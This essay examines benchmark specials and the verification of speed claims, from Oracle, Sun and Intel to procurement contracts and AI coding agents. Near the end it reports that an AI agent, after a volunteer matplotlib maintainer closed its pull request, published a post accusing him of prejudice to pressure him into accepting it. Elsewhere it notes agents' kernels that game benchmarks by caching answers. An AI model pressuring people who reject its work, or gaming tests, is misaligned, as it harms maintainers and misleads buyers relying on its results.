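In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. A database normally records how to undo each change, in case a transaction fails halfway. A discrete transaction held its changes back until the end, so the database did not need an undo record. This worked only for short transactions that changed a few items and did not have to read their own changes, such as the simple bank transaction in TPC-A.

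The Standish Group said that a typical customer would never use the option. It called the option a benchmark special, a feature whose main purpose is to improve a benchmark result, and said that Oracle had violated the spirit of the TPC. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which mentioned neither benchmark specials nor the spirit of the TPC. Shanley thought this defence had some merit. The rules required commercially available software, and Oracle sold the option to its customers. A company whose transactions were equally short could have used it. But the TPC-A score overstated the performance that an ordinary business application would get.

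The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but in September 1993 it banned any product, technology or pricing whose primary purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The rule took effect for TPC-A in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against it and had withdrawn all its results by October, so nobody found out whether a feature with a real but rare use would have passed.

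The rule's reference to purpose is hard to apply to coding agents. If a developer tells an agent to raise a benchmark score, every change it makes has that purpose, including changes that help all users. The other half of the rule is more useful, because an auditor can measure whether a change also speeds up other work.

The dispute also led the TPC to create certified auditors in late 1993, who must approve a result before the vendor submits or publicises it. Until then, the TPC had reviewed reports only after publication, so a false result could appear in advertisements for months before anyone removed it. The policies of the TPC (2015) require prospective auditors to take an exam, attend an interview and serve an apprenticeship. A vendor can appeal an auditor's decision, and rivals can still challenge a result after the auditor has approved it.

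An auditor can stop a false result only if the vendor submits it for audit. On 27 August 2009, Oracle began advertising in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a published IBM result on TPC-C, a later TPC benchmark. It said it would provide the evidence on 14 October. In *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), the TPC objected that Oracle had no TPC result when the advertisements ran and had not defined the system it was describing. The TPC ordered Oracle to stop running them.

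The TPC fined Oracle $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). In 2019, the TPC still listed $10,000 as its highest fine for one infraction and expulsion as its worst penalty (TPC, 2019). Fines of that size are unlikely to deter a large company, since vendors were already spending hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars to run TPC benchmarks in the 1990s. The TPC also has little power over companies that never joined. A start-up selling an agent-written database can avoid the TPC's rules by advertising a private benchmark or one customer's experience. Oracle later advertised a database machine as "20x Faster" based on one retailer's move from IBM, and IBM complained to the advertising industry's own regulator rather than to the TPC.

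### Compilers that recognise the test

SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, publishes the best-known processor benchmarks. It distributes them as source code, which a compiler must translate into instructions for a particular chip. Several processor vendors also write compilers, so they can raise a chip's score by changing only the compiler.

SPEC's first suite, from 1989, had ten programs. One of them, matrix300, only multiplied matrices, and a single line of code took up 99 percent of its running time. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* compares two versions of a compiler on this suite. The enhanced version made matrix300 more than nine times faster and left the running times of eight other programs essentially unchanged. A ninefold gain on one program in ten raises the geometric mean by about 25 percent, even if the other nine don't improve.

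Vendors also chose different compiler settings for each program. In 1993, one vendor used 18 settings for a single program, some with a wide range of possible values. Few customers would spend that much time tuning their own software. SPEC now requires every published result to include a "base" score, for which the vendor must use one set of optimisations across a suite. Vendors may also publish a "peak" score, with separate tuning for each program.

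The best-known benchmark special came from Sun Microsystems, which sold servers with its own processors. Sun's compiler sped up 179.art, a program in SPEC's 2000 floating-point suite. Luu puts the gain at 12 times, while *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark* (McCalpin, 2003) puts it at 7.1 times on Sun's early 900 MHz systems. McCalpin worked for IBM, a direct rival, so he had no obvious reason to choose the smaller number. The suite contained 14 programs, so a 7.1-fold gain on one raises the overall score by 15 percent, and a 12-fold gain raises it by 19 percent.

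McCalpin wrote about a newer optimisation that made another program, 171.swim, 4.6 times faster. The program simulates shallow water on a square grid and normally reads its data from memory at every time step. Sun's compiler appeared to have rearranged the work so that the program could calculate many steps each time it read the data. Together, the two optimisations raised Sun's overall score by about 28 percent.

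McCalpin had co-written a report on this technique and accepted that it was valid, but he objected that swim is a toy. A compiler needs to analyse many special cases to apply the technique to swim's code, and he expected it to fail on the irregular grids that real ocean models use. A fully general version would have to cover every way of writing the same equations. He thought a vendor might reasonably cover only some of them, and asked "how many is enough to avoid the label 'benchmark special'?"

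Customers had a simpler reason to doubt such scores. In eWeek's *Sun Promotes Upcoming 1GHz UltraSPARC Chip*, the analyst Nathan Brookwood said that much of the improvement in Sun's new scores came from the compiler, and most people do not recompile their applications when they buy a faster processor. Sun criticized IBM for testing a chip with only one processor using a cache that several normally share. Both companies may have reported accurate measurements that few customers could expect to match.

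### Intel's compiler and 2,600 results

SPEC's next major case concerned xalancbmk, a program in its 2017 suite that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. In 2024, SPEC added a note to results for Intel processors after ruling that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up this program in a way that would help few other programs. The note was added to about 2,600 results, according to Morphy's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*.

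The effect on the overall score was much smaller than in Sun's case, though a few percent can still decide a close comparison between two servers. Morphy cites Michael Larabel of the hardware site Phoronix, who estimated that the optimisation could have added 9 percent to Intel's integer score for single tasks and about 4 percent to its score for many copies run at once. If the whole gain came from one program in ten, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast in the first case and 1.5 times as fast in the second.

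ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* found the effect in published results. It compared a server tested with the older compiler to one with a newer, slightly faster Intel processor, tested with a compiler that lacked the optimisation. The newer server was faster on nine of the ten programs, as expected from its higher clock speed, but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

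Morphy wrote that Intel had cheated and that SPEC had invalidated the results. SPEC's note is more restrained, saying that SPEC will no longer publish results that use the optimisation but will keep the old ones in the database for reference. By the time SPEC added the notes, Intel had already removed the optimisation from its compiler, and most of the affected results were for an earlier generation of processors. Many customers had presumably bought their servers before the correction.

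### SPEC's new test for a benchmark special

On 5 May 2026, SPEC (2026) released its first new processor benchmarks in almost a decade, a set of 52 in four suites. Three-quarters of them are new and the rest have heavily revised inputs, so most tricks that depended on the old programs should no longer work. SPEC also wrote a detailed procedure for deciding whether an optimisation is a benchmark special.

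An optimisation counts as a special if someone shows that it recognises a SPEC program by its name or another identifying mark, that the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or that the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A vendor can defend an optimisation by showing that it works on at least one real program written independently of SPEC. The vendor runs that program ten times with and ten times without the optimisation, and the median time must improve by more than 1.75 percent. SPEC must be able to inspect the program, its build scripts and its inputs.

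If both sides prove their case, or neither does, SPEC considers less decisive evidence. An optimisation that applies only under conditions too specific to occur in real software suggests a special. It helps the vendor if an established open-source compiler project has accepted the method. It also helps if each fixed number in the optimisation, such as the size of the block of data to process at once, is close to the best value for at least one real program.

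SPEC has therefore answered McCalpin's question, at least in part. One independent program can be enough, even if the optimisation makes the benchmark several times faster and the real program only 2 percent faster. An agent could meet this low standard by luck. If an optimisation has no effect on speed and single runs vary by 2 percent, the medians of two sets of ten runs will still differ by more than 1.75 percent in the vendor's favour about once in 20 tries. An agent that tested the optimisation on 50 programs would find two or three apparent successes. If single runs vary by only 1 percent, the chance falls to roughly one in 2,000. SPEC can guard against lucky results by repeating the winning test itself and asking how many programs the vendor tried.

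A large gain on one program does not prove that anyone cheated. Within days of the release, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, a free compiler that many companies use. The newer version made one encryption program 63 percent faster on an Intel system, 90 percent faster on an AMD system and 129 percent faster on an NVIDIA system. The speed of most other integer programs hardly changed. ServeTheHome could not tell which of the compiler's many improvements was responsible. The gain looks much like Sun's on 179.art, and one would have to examine the compiler to learn whether other encryption software would also benefit.

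SPEC does not employ independent auditors. Its rules assume that the tester is honest, and vendors may publish results without review, although SPEC encourages them to submit results for review by its members. SPEC relies more on the threat of inspection. Any SPEC member can ask for the raw files behind a published result, and the company must make them available within ten working days. The files then become public, and a rival can use them in its own marketing. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000 but turns out to have used 50 chips, while its rival scored 999 with only 25.

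Relying on rivals to check results after publication is cheaper than auditing them beforehand, but it depends on the rivals knowing what to look for. In Intel's case, the files could show which compiler and settings a vendor had used, but not what the compiler did internally.

### Licences that forbid publication

Rivals and customers can check a benchmark only if they are free to run their own and publish the results. Many software licences forbid this through a term called a DeWitt clause. The clause is named after David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin, who created a database benchmark with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill in the early 1980s.

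Luu's *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired* reproduces the benchmark results, in which Oracle did badly. Some of the tests measured joins, which match rows from two tables. Without indexes to help it find rows, Oracle scored above 300 on all three joins (lower is better), while the commercial version of its rival INGRES scored between 1.8 and 2.6. A specialised database machine also scored above 300. With an index, Oracle took about nine times as long as INGRES on the first join. Luu repeats, as hearsay, a story that Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison tried to have DeWitt fired and that Oracle then added a ban on publishing benchmarks to its licence.

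Other vendors adopted similar terms. Luu compared the licences of three major database vendors and found that Oracle and Microsoft required prior consent to publish benchmark results. IBM let customers publish without prior consent if they disclosed their complete method, installed the latest updates and followed IBM's tuning advice. Salesforce, which sells business software as an online service, prohibited customers from using the service for benchmarking at all.

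Vendors argue that unapproved tests mislead the public because a reviewer may use an old version of the product or configure it badly. This does happen, but IBM's terms deal with the problem without giving IBM a veto, which a vendor can use to block accurate results as easily as faulty ones. The terms also give readers the information they need to judge whether the tester configured the product fairly.

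The best-known court case over a ban on publishing benchmark results or reviews began in July 1999, when the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including one from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked the company for permission and been refused. After the unfavourable review, the company protested and quoted a notice printed on its disks, which barred customers from publishing benchmark results or reviews without its consent.

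New York's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 a state court ordered the company to stop using the notice. According to FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, the court found the notice potentially deceptive. The notice described the bans as "rules and regulations", but the licence agreement did not contain them and was, by its own terms, the entire agreement. Customers could therefore have concluded that the bans came from some outside authority. The court also ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting the publication of test results again.

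The ruling was narrow. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) pointed out that the court did not hold such bans unenforceable in general. A vendor can avoid the fault the court relied on by putting the ban in the licence itself and describing it accurately. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* noted that bans on publishing benchmarks were common in database licences and had seriously impeded research. Several researchers had considered challenging the bans, but none had.

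Competition may have weakened these clauses more than the court did. In November 2021, Databricks, which sells a data-analysis platform, announced an audited TPC record for large analytical queries. It also cited a comparison by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in which its system was 2.7 times faster than its rival Snowflake's. The TPC's auditors had not checked that comparison.

Snowflake ran the test itself and reported less than half the time that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center had reported for Snowflake's system. Databricks objected that Snowflake had used a ready-made copy of the test data, and said that the system was much slower with freshly loaded data. The two companies never agreed on a number. During the dispute, Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause and Snowflake soon dropped its own, so customers could now run the comparison and publish the results. Under Databricks's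 new terms, a competitor that tests Databricks must let Databricks test its product in return.

### An outsider's test of Cloudflare and Vercel

An outsider can sometimes achieve more than a standards body, if the test is public and the vendor is willing to investigate. In October 2025, the developer Theo Browne published a benchmark comparing Cloudflare with Vercel on processor-heavy tasks, such as rendering web pages. It showed gaps of up to 3.5 times between the two platforms, with Cloudflare slower on most tasks. Because the test code was public, Cloudflare's engineers could run the same tests and look for the causes.

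Some of the causes were Cloudflare's own. Its system sometimes queued a request behind a slow one when it could have started another copy of the program, and an old memory setting made programs clean up their memory too often. Cloudflare fixed both for all its customers. It also improved the software that adapts Next.js applications to its platform, which had been copying data unnecessarily.

Other causes were in the test itself. Browne measured response times from his own computer, so the results included network delays. One program ran React in its slower development mode on Cloudflare but not on Vercel. The investigation also helped Vercel, because Cloudflare's engineers proposed a fix for some mathematical functions that were slow in Node.js, the software on which Vercel ran the tests.

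Customers of both companies gained from this dispute, although no referee took part and nobody paid a fine. Browne had no formal power, but he had the right to publish and a large audience. A small customer with the same evidence might have received no reply.

### How MLPerf combines review and audit

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for AI hardware and software, uses elements of both older systems. In each round, companies submit their results, code and logs by a common deadline to MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmarks. They then examine each other's submissions and can raise objections before MLCommons publishes the results and companies advertise them. In the "closed" division, everyone must run an equivalent model, which makes the results comparable. Companies that want to change the model can enter the "open" division.

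MLPerf has also used automatic tests to catch common shortcuts in inference, the running of a finished model. One test sends the same input repeatedly and checks whether the system becomes suspiciously fast, which would suggest that it stores its answers. Another samples outputs during the timed run and compares them with those from a separate accuracy run. These tests address two of the tricks that NVIDIA found in its agents' kernels. An independent auditor may also examine a few submissions, some chosen at random and others by the reviewers. Random selection makes cheating risky for every submitter without the expense of auditing every result.

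MLPerf's weakness is its schedule. Rounds take place a few times a year and the review takes weeks, so if a product changes every day, the tested version will be out of date before its score appears.

### Rules for software that changes every day

SPEC's rules treat a published result as a promise that others can obtain the same performance, so the tested components must be available to buy or download, with documentation and support. If an agent rewrites a program every night, others cannot obtain the tested version unless the developer keeps it available. The developer can easily archive the exact build, publish its cryptographic fingerprint, and attach the claim to that build instead of to the product's name.

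| Existing rule | What has to change for software rewritten daily |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure report | Generate it automatically for every release, with raw timings and settings |
| Ban on benchmark specials | Judge changes by their effect on other workloads, since the agent's purpose is always the score |
| Raw files within ten working days | Keep old builds and logs, so that a challenger can still test the version in the claim |
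| Audit before publication | Audit selected releases, and let the approval lapse after a major change |
| No advertising without a published result | Nothing |

SPEC's comparison of performance with an optimisation switched on and off will be harder to apply to AI-generated software. A compiler usually has a setting for each optimisation, but an agent may spread one over hundreds of small edits that no single setting turns off. An auditor could instead reverse groups of edits and time the program again, although some edits will depend on others.

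An agent's complete log shows which files it opened, which tests it ran and which changes it discarded, a kind of evidence that compiler engineers seldom left. If the log shows that the agent read the benchmark's input files just before it added a special case for them, the auditor has good evidence of a benchmark special. But no log would show whether a public benchmark was in the model's training data.

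The cost of an audit is harder to establish than the cost of a benchmark. Shanley's 1998 figure of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars covers whole benchmark campaigns and does not separate out the auditor's cost. Processor tests need less equipment, but a representative run of SPEC's new suites can still take more than 24 hours.

Suppose a full benchmark run occupies a server for 24 hours at $10 an hour, and an expert needs two days at $1,500 a day to review the code and the report. One audit then costs $3,240. If the software changes daily, auditing every version would cost about $1.2 million a year, almost all of it for the expert's time. Running the benchmark every day but paying for an expert review only once a quarter would cost about $100,000. A small company could save most of that $100,000 by auditing only the versions it advertises, at $3,240 per claim.

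The calculation assumes the workload and scripts already exist. For a new kind of software, someone has to write them first, and vendors have to agree they are fair. The TPC took more than a year to turn DebitCredit, a test many in the industry already admired, into its first benchmark.

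## Writing performance checks into a purchase

A single buyer can skip the slowest part of that work, which is getting others to agree that a test is fair. Its own logs already show what the software will have to do. If the buyer tests on that workload before signing and writes the speed it expects into the contract, the vendor is obliged to deliver the advertised speedup.

Suppose an insurer expects to spend $2 million on database servers over three years. A vendor offers a database that a coding agent has rewritten, and advertises it as "twice as fast". If that is true for the insurer's own queries, the insurer needs half as many servers and saves $1 million. Moving to the new database costs $300,000 in licences and staff time.

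### From advertisement to contract term

The insurer first copies its database, then logs every query and its arrival time for two months. It needs the copy because a query that updates a customer's address tests nothing if the customer is missing. It needs the arrival times because queries that arrive together compete for the same rows and memory, so a database may handle them well one at a time but badly when they overlap as they do in real use.

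Next, the insurer splits the log at random, giving half to the vendors and holding back the rest. It splits by whole days to preserve the mixture of queries. Because the log covers two months, the insurer can put one month-end billing run, its heaviest load, in each half.

The baseline is the insurer's current database, in its latest version, tuned by someone who knows it. The vendor should get as many days to tune the new database. Tuning the baseline sometimes removes the reason to buy. If it makes the old database 1.5 times faster, the three-year server bill falls to $1.33 million without a purchase. Switching would then save only another $333,000, which hardly covers the cost of the move.

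The insurer runs the tuned old database, the new one and any rival products on the same machines, in random order. If a product is a cloud service, the insurer cannot choose the machines, so it should also compare the bill for the whole workload.

The threshold for a pass can come from the buyer's own finances. If the number of servers falls in proportion to the speedup σ, then

saving = $2,000,000 × (1 − 1/σ)

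The saving equals the $300,000 cost of moving at a speedup of about 1.18, so the buyer loses money at any lower speedup. A threshold of 1.6 would secure a saving of $750,000 and still let the vendor fall somewhat short of the speedup of 2 it advertises. The contract also has to define a pass statistically. If it requires the average of the runs to reach 1.6, a product with a true speedup of exactly 1.6 will fail about half the time. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 1.6 protects the buyer, but a vendor will then want a lower threshold.

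Slow cases need their own limits, commonly set at the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 out of 100 queries finish. This matters because a screen that needs 20 queries has an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the slowest 1 percent. A limit for each type of query would also catch a fault like the SQLite rewrite's slow lookups.

The insurer's acceptance test, which the delivered software must pass before the insurer has to accept or pay for it, might look like this:

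| Subject | Example of a term |
|---|---|
| Typical speed | At least 1.6 times the tuned baseline over the whole held-back log |
| Slow cases | 99th percentile no higher than the baseline's; no type of query more than 1.5 times slower |
| Memory | At most 256 gigabytes per server at the peak |
| Cost | A projected three-year server bill of at most $1.25 million |
| Correctness | The same answers as the baseline, and, as in TPC-A, no lost data after a crash |
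| Updates | A new test before each major release, with the old version available for another year |
| Remedy | A lower price between 1.18 and 1.6; a refund and help with moving back below 1.18 |

For each later test, the insurer should record a new log but keep the old one. If the new version is slower than the old version on the old log, the vendor has made the product worse. If both versions are slow on the new log, the insurer's workload has probably changed, and the vendor should not have to pay for that. Without the old log and the old version, the two sides could argue about the cause for months.

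### What a test is worth

Suppose the insurer saves the full $1 million if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The insurer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the claim is true. Buying without a test is then worth 0.4 × $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $100,000 on average.

A perfectly reliable test costs $30,000. With it, the insurer moves only if the claim is true, so it gains $700,000 in 40 percent of cases and avoids the cost of moving in the rest. The average gain is 0.4 × $700,000 − $30,000 = $250,000, which is $150,000 more than buying untested. The insurer could therefore pay up to $180,000 for the test without doing worse than buying untested.

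Real tests make mistakes. If a test passes a share *a* of true claims and a share *b* of false ones, and the insurer buys whenever the product passes, the average is

$280,000 × *a* − $180,000 × *b* − $30,000

| Test | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Average value to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $250,000 |
| Good | 90% | 20% | $186,000 |
| Easy for vendors to tune to | 100% | 80% | $106,000 |
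| Poor | 70% | 50% | $76,000 |
| No test | – | – | $100,000 |

The test in the third row pays for itself even though four out of five false claims pass it. Mistaken purchases are so expensive here that a test that never rejects a good product needs to catch only one false claim in six to pay for itself. The poor test is worse than no test because it also rejects 30 percent of the good products, each worth $700,000 to the insurer.

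A test that is worthwhile for a large purchase may not be for a smaller one, because recording and replaying a workload takes much the same effort at any scale. A company with a tenth of the insurer's costs and savings would gain $10,000 on average by buying without a test. If it first paid $30,000 for a perfect test, it would lose $2,000 on average. A rough test that costs $5,000 could still be worthwhile.

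Whether a test is worth paying for also depends on how likely the insurer already thinks the claim is to be true. A perfect $30,000 test is worth it if the insurer puts that probability between about 4 and 90 percent. Below that range, the insurer should decline the purchase, and above it, the insurer should buy without testing.

A refund can give a buyer some of the protection of a test. If $80,000 of the $300,000 is the licence fee, and the vendor returns it when the claim fails, buying untested is worth $148,000 instead of $100,000. That is still well short of the $250,000 from testing first, because the insurer has spent $220,000 on a failed migration even after the refund. Testing before the migration is better than relying on a refund afterwards, though a contract can include both.

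These figures cover only the cases where the claim is entirely true or entirely false. A database advertised as twice as fast may turn out to be 1.3 times as fast, which would save the insurer $460,000 and still justify the move.

### Trials on the buyer's own work

Companies rarely publish the offers they rejected, and there is no known purchase of agent-written software that depended on such a test. The chat service Discord provides a good example with human-written software. By 2020, it had moved all but one of its databases from Cassandra to ScyllaDB, a faster rewrite of Cassandra in another programming language. The last database held trillions of messages on 177 servers.

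Bo Ingram, a Discord engineer, explained on the company's blog in 2023 why that one had to wait. Discord wanted more experience with ScyllaDB, and had found in its own tests that the new database was too slow at reading messages in the reverse of their stored order. Discord needed to read messages this way, though many users never would. ScyllaDB's developers fixed the problem, and Discord then moved its messages to 72 ScyllaDB servers. The 99th percentile latency for reading old messages fell from between 40 and 125 milliseconds under Cassandra to 15 milliseconds.

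The fall from 177 servers to 72 overstates Discord's gain in efficiency, because the new servers had 9 terabytes of disk each, while the old ones averaged 4. Discord had also added software that merged identical requests before they reached the database, which probably accounts for some of the improvement in speed. But the trial exposed a weakness that mattered to Discord while the vendor still had a reason to fix it, which is what a buyer's test should do.

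The nearest case for agent-written code is the research trial in which none of six coding agents matched the kernel that a live AI service already used. An operator with those results would keep its existing code, regardless of the speedups the agents had achieved on public benchmarks.

### Rules for public buyers

In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases, including ordinary software, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The government is now rewriting the regulation. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the government had formally proposed eight of the 12 planned sets of changes by September, with no date for final versions. Nearly all agencies already use the new text under temporary deviations from the old one. The Department of Defense (DoD) adopted the new part on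 quality assurance on 1 February 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, also instructs its staff to follow that part.

Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, no contract may prevent the government from inspecting what it buys, and agencies must normally reject anything that does not meet the contract's requirements. Agencies can also accept it on condition that the vendor corrects the fault by a set date. These powers help with a slow program only if the contract specifies a speed. Otherwise, an agency that relied on an advertised speed may have nothing to measure the delivery against.

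Before delivery, agencies buying commercial products must rely on the vendor's own quality system instead of government testing, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* text has a similar rule, qualified by "to the maximum extent practicable". The restriction ends when the vendor presents the product for acceptance, so it still allows an acceptance test. It also does not obviously stop an agency from comparing products before it awards a contract.

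For small purchases of any kind, agencies also rely on the vendor's testing by default. A contracting officer can depart from this default after weighing the product's intended use, the potential losses from defects, the chance that the vendor will replace faulty work without a dispute, and the cost of detailed inspection. The insurer used much the same quantities in its calculation.

The White House budget office, OMB, set more demanding rules on testing, but only for AI systems. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. It requires agencies to test proposed systems as far as practicable before awarding a contract, and to write contracts that let them evaluate the system regularly afterwards. The OECD's policy database, in *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance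 (M-25-22)* (2026), still listed it in July as setting federal requirements.

Agencies must use data they have defined themselves for independent evaluations. This data should resemble what is used in practice and be inaccessible to the vendor. If the vendor runs the tests instead, the agency must ask for results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, where practicable. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one fails.

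M-25-22 does not cover a database with no AI inside it, even if an AI agent wrote every line. It would normally cover a coding agent bought for an agency's programmers. The memo excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally, common commercial products with AI embedded in them, national security systems and purchases by intelligence agencies. Agencies must still consider whether a solicitation should require vendors to disclose their use of AI. They can also copy the memo's testing terms into an ordinary software contract, since the FAR leaves it to contracting officers to set suitable quality requirements.

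GSA's new contract clause similarly covers AI the government buys but generally leaves out tools that contractors use internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies to contracts that involve large language models. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that degrades performance. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could presumably include speed. It may also suspend use of the model at any time. The Pentagon's October guidance on buying AI concerns truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), so it adds little for a buyer worried about running time.

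NIST's guidance is voluntary and also deals with language models. Until 31 March 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft about running benchmark tests in a valid and reproducible way. A companion publication on statistics, which lists procurers among its intended readers, reports NIST's analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST found that its preferred method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current practice. A software buyer could borrow the general approach, but neither document was written for tests such as timing a database.

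British and European procurement rules apply to software regardless of how the vendor wrote it. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, contracts worth more than £5 million normally need at least three key performance indicators. The public body must assess the supplier against them at least once a year and publish the result. Speed on a recorded workload could be one of these indicators. The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, requires public buyers to choose award criteria that let them verify the information bidders provide, and to check that information if they have doubts. Buyers may also ask for a test report from an accredited body. A newer EU proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would add what Covington describes as "sovereignty" requirements for cloud providers, which do not concern performance.

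| Rule | Ordinary software written by AI | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| FAR Part 46 | Applies | Applies |
| OMB memo M-25-22 | Only the question of disclosing AI use | Applies, with exceptions |
| GSA clause | Normally does not apply | Applies to contracts for language models |
| NIST guidance | Not written for it | Voluntary, for language models |
| UK Procurement Act and EU directive | Apply | Apply |

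A US agency has to plan for tests on data the vendor cannot see when it buys a chatbot, but it must decide for itself whether to plan such tests when it buys a payroll system written by an AI agent.

### Sharing the cost

Small buyers can share the fixed cost of a test. Suppose ten companies, each a tenth of the insurer's size, split a $30,000 test. Because their workloads differ, the shared test is less reliable for each of them than a private one. If it passes 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, the purchase is worth an average of $18,600 to each company, compared with $10,000 without a test. The benefit disappears if their workloads have little in common, so sharing suits a group of dental practices with the same booking software better than ten assorted start-ups. The members also need permission to share the results, so they may have to negotiate a DeWitt clause out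 of the licence.

Pooling already happens in a few places. The e18e group runs one set of web-framework benchmarks that any developer can consult. In the US government, OMB told GSA to build a shared repository of purchasing tools and practices for federal agencies, and barred contracts that stop an agency from disclosing test results internally. These examples show that buyers can organise pooled testing, but the case that it leads to better purchases still rests more on calculation than on evidence.

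### Confidential workloads and tuned trials

An insurer's queries contain medical and financial details, and even without names they could reveal its business plans. The simplest protection is to test the program where the data is already kept. OMB suggests that agencies consider a test environment on their own networks, and a private buyer can do the same with any product it can run on its own machines.

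The half of the log that vendors receive needs more care, because removing personal data can change how fast the database runs. If a third of the orders come from one large customer, the database will use that customer's rows constantly. Replacing each occurrence of a name with a different random string would spread the load evenly and make the test too easy. The insurer should instead give each value its own substitute of the same length, use it wherever that value appears, and then check that the current database takes about as long on the altered log as on the original. Repeated patterns can still identify people, so vendors should also sign a confidentiality agreement.

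If the product runs only on the vendor's cloud, or neither side will hand anything over, a third party can hold both the program and the data. NIST has long experience with this arrangement. In its new AI Technology Evaluation programme, developers voluntarily submit models, and NIST runs them on blind data in a sequestered environment, starting with image analysis. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* describe common data, metrics and scoring for all participants. But a buyer cannot send NIST a vendor's database to check, because NIST does not test products or choose which systems to evaluate, and accepts only technology that its owner has submitted. Commercial buyers would need a private laboratory or an industry consortium, and someone other than the vendor should choose it.

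Vendors will tune their products to a trial, and much of that tuning is welcome, because the insurer wants a database adapted to its real queries. Testing on the held-back half of the log shows whether the changes also help with the rest of the insurer's work. A problem arises if the vendor's best engineers spend three weeks adjusting the product for the trial and the insurer then receives the standard version. The contract should require the vendor to deliver the exact build and settings that passed. The vendor should also record the hours its staff spent on tuning, because if each major update needs another three weeks of expert work to reach the same speed, the insurer has to include that labour in the price.

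## How open-source maintainers judge speed claims from agents

Outsiders propose changes to an open-source project's code by sending pull requests, which its maintainers may merge or reject. The maintainers cannot write a refund into a contract, so a contributor whose speedup turns out to be worthless owes the project nothing. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they have to look after whatever they merge for as long as the project lasts.

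A contributor who fixes a bug can usually prove it with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Ordinary tests can't prove a speedup, because the old code already gives the right answers. They would also pass if the change made the program thousands of times slower, as happened with the Rust version of SQLite. To check a gain of a few percent, a maintainer may need more than a day of machine time, while an agent can write another pull request in minutes.

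### A 36 percent speedup in matplotlib

Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an open issue on its website suggested replacing a function that joins arrays as columns with a faster equivalent. The issue carried the label "Good first issue" and described a minor potential gain (Willison, 2026). An AI agent posting under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a patch.

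The agent's blog post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), gave the result as a "36% speedup", from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. That figure, which was already in the issue, means that a single function call takes 36 percent less time, a speedup of 1.57 times. Each call saves 7.45 microseconds, so a program would have to make about 134,000 calls to save one second. A maintainer can't tell from the figure whether any real chart makes enough calls for its user to notice the difference.

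The replacement was also harder than it looked because the two functions treat some array shapes differently. The agent's first version replaced 52 calls in 20 files and broke the project's automatic build, according to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026). A later version changed only three places, all of which the agent had checked.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project had set the issue aside for people learning to contribute. He wrote on the request that running time was only one of the project's goals, along with trust, community health and limiting the burden of review.

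The agent responded with a post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated about his motives. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he called the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later apologised. Its operator came forward and denied telling it to write the attack, and Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he found this plausible. As a volunteer, he spent days on the dispute, which was over a saving of 7 microseconds per call.

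The agent had argued that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. That principle is fair, since who wrote a function doesn't affect how fast it runs. But someone has to spend time checking those merits, and this project had meant to spend that time training a person.

### What happens to such requests

The largest study of these requests is *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026). It started with 71,677 pull requests that six coding agents had opened by October 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). A text filter picked out 7,660 that seemed to concern performance, and AI models narrowed these to 1,613. The researchers read all of those and confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. Projects had merged 625 of the fixes and closed 480 without merging, a merge rate of 57 percent if the 157 still open are excluded.

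Few of the decisions showed any sign that someone had measured the speed. Half of the merges happened within about 70 minutes. Of the rejections, 61 percent gave no reason, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3 percent.

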